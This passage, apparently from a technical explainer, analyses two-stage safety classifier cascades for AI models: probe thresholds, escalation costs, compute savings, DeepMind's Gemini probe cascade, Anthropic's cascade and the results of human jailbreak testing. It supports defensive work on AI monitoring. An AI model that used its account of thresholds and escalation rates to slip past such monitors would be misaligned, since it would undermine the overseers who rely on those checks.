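|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 3.29 | None | 0.05% | 39% |
| Probe, then second check | 1.60 | 5.5% | 0.05% | 83% |

Both designs refuse the same share of harmless exchanges, but the second design catches more than twice as many harmful ones. In that design, the first check's limit mainly determines how many harmful exchanges reach the second check, whose limit mainly determines how many users get an unnecessary refusal. Anthropic set the limits of its earlier cascade this way, with the first loose enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests.

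The best place for the first limit depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given its probe score. Without a second check, refusing makes sense if

p · B > (1 − p) · C

where B is the cost of missing harm and C is the cost of a wrong refusal. With a second check that costs k, catches a share r of harm and wrongly refuses a share f of benign exchanges, escalating makes sense if

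p · r · B > k + (1 − p) · f · C

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and running a check is a hundredth as bad as a wrong refusal. A system that uses only the probe should refuse when p is above about 0.1%. If it can also run the second check from the table, it should escalate when p is above about 0.002%, a threshold nearly 50 times lower.

In practice, the computing budget may limit how many exchanges can be escalated before these costs do. If running the second-stage classifier on one exchange takes 1 unit of compute, Anthropic's earlier cascade used roughly 0.43 units per exchange: 0.33 to run a language model about a third that size on every exchange, and 0.10 to escalate about 10% of them. A probe uses almost no compute, so escalating 5.5% of exchanges brings the total to about 0.055 units, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.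 With a probe, doubling the share of exchanges escalated would therefore roughly double the compute used.

Google DeepMind's cascade sets two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone. It also reports that a cascade can make fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide enough that these rankings could change.

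The upper limit saves some calls to the language model, but it is hard to justify when harm is very rare. In the bell-curve example, with 10 harmful exchanges per million, harm is as likely as not only once the score reaches about 5.3. Only about 1% of harmful exchanges score that high, so the operator would gain little by skipping the second check. Anthropic escalates every exchange above its single first limit. It then averages the log-odds from both stages, weighting the probe 0.55 and the text classifier 0.45, so a strong classifier score can outweigh the probe's.

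A second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. In a 2025 study of classifiers that use less compute, Cunningham and colleagues found that probes work well as a first stage. One reason may be that, in the later tests, the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

Attacks by human testers give weaker evidence about the complete system. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system, compared with five in 569,000 on the cascade without a probe. If attempts were independent and the final system were as vulnerable as that cascade, 198,000 attempts would reveal at most one weakness about half the time. With the probe, the system needed much less computation and showed no clear loss of security, but these counts are too small to show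 that security improved.

A long memory also adds less to a probe when the first limit is loose. With a 1% target for false alarms, the Iris probe caught 4.5 percentage points more of the harmful sessions than the memoryless probe did. The gap was only 1.4 points with a 5% target, which is closer to how a first stage operates. The second stage can also read the earlier text and supply context that a simple probe lacks. A recurrent probe is more useful when it has to act alone, or when the operator needs to know which passage to stop.
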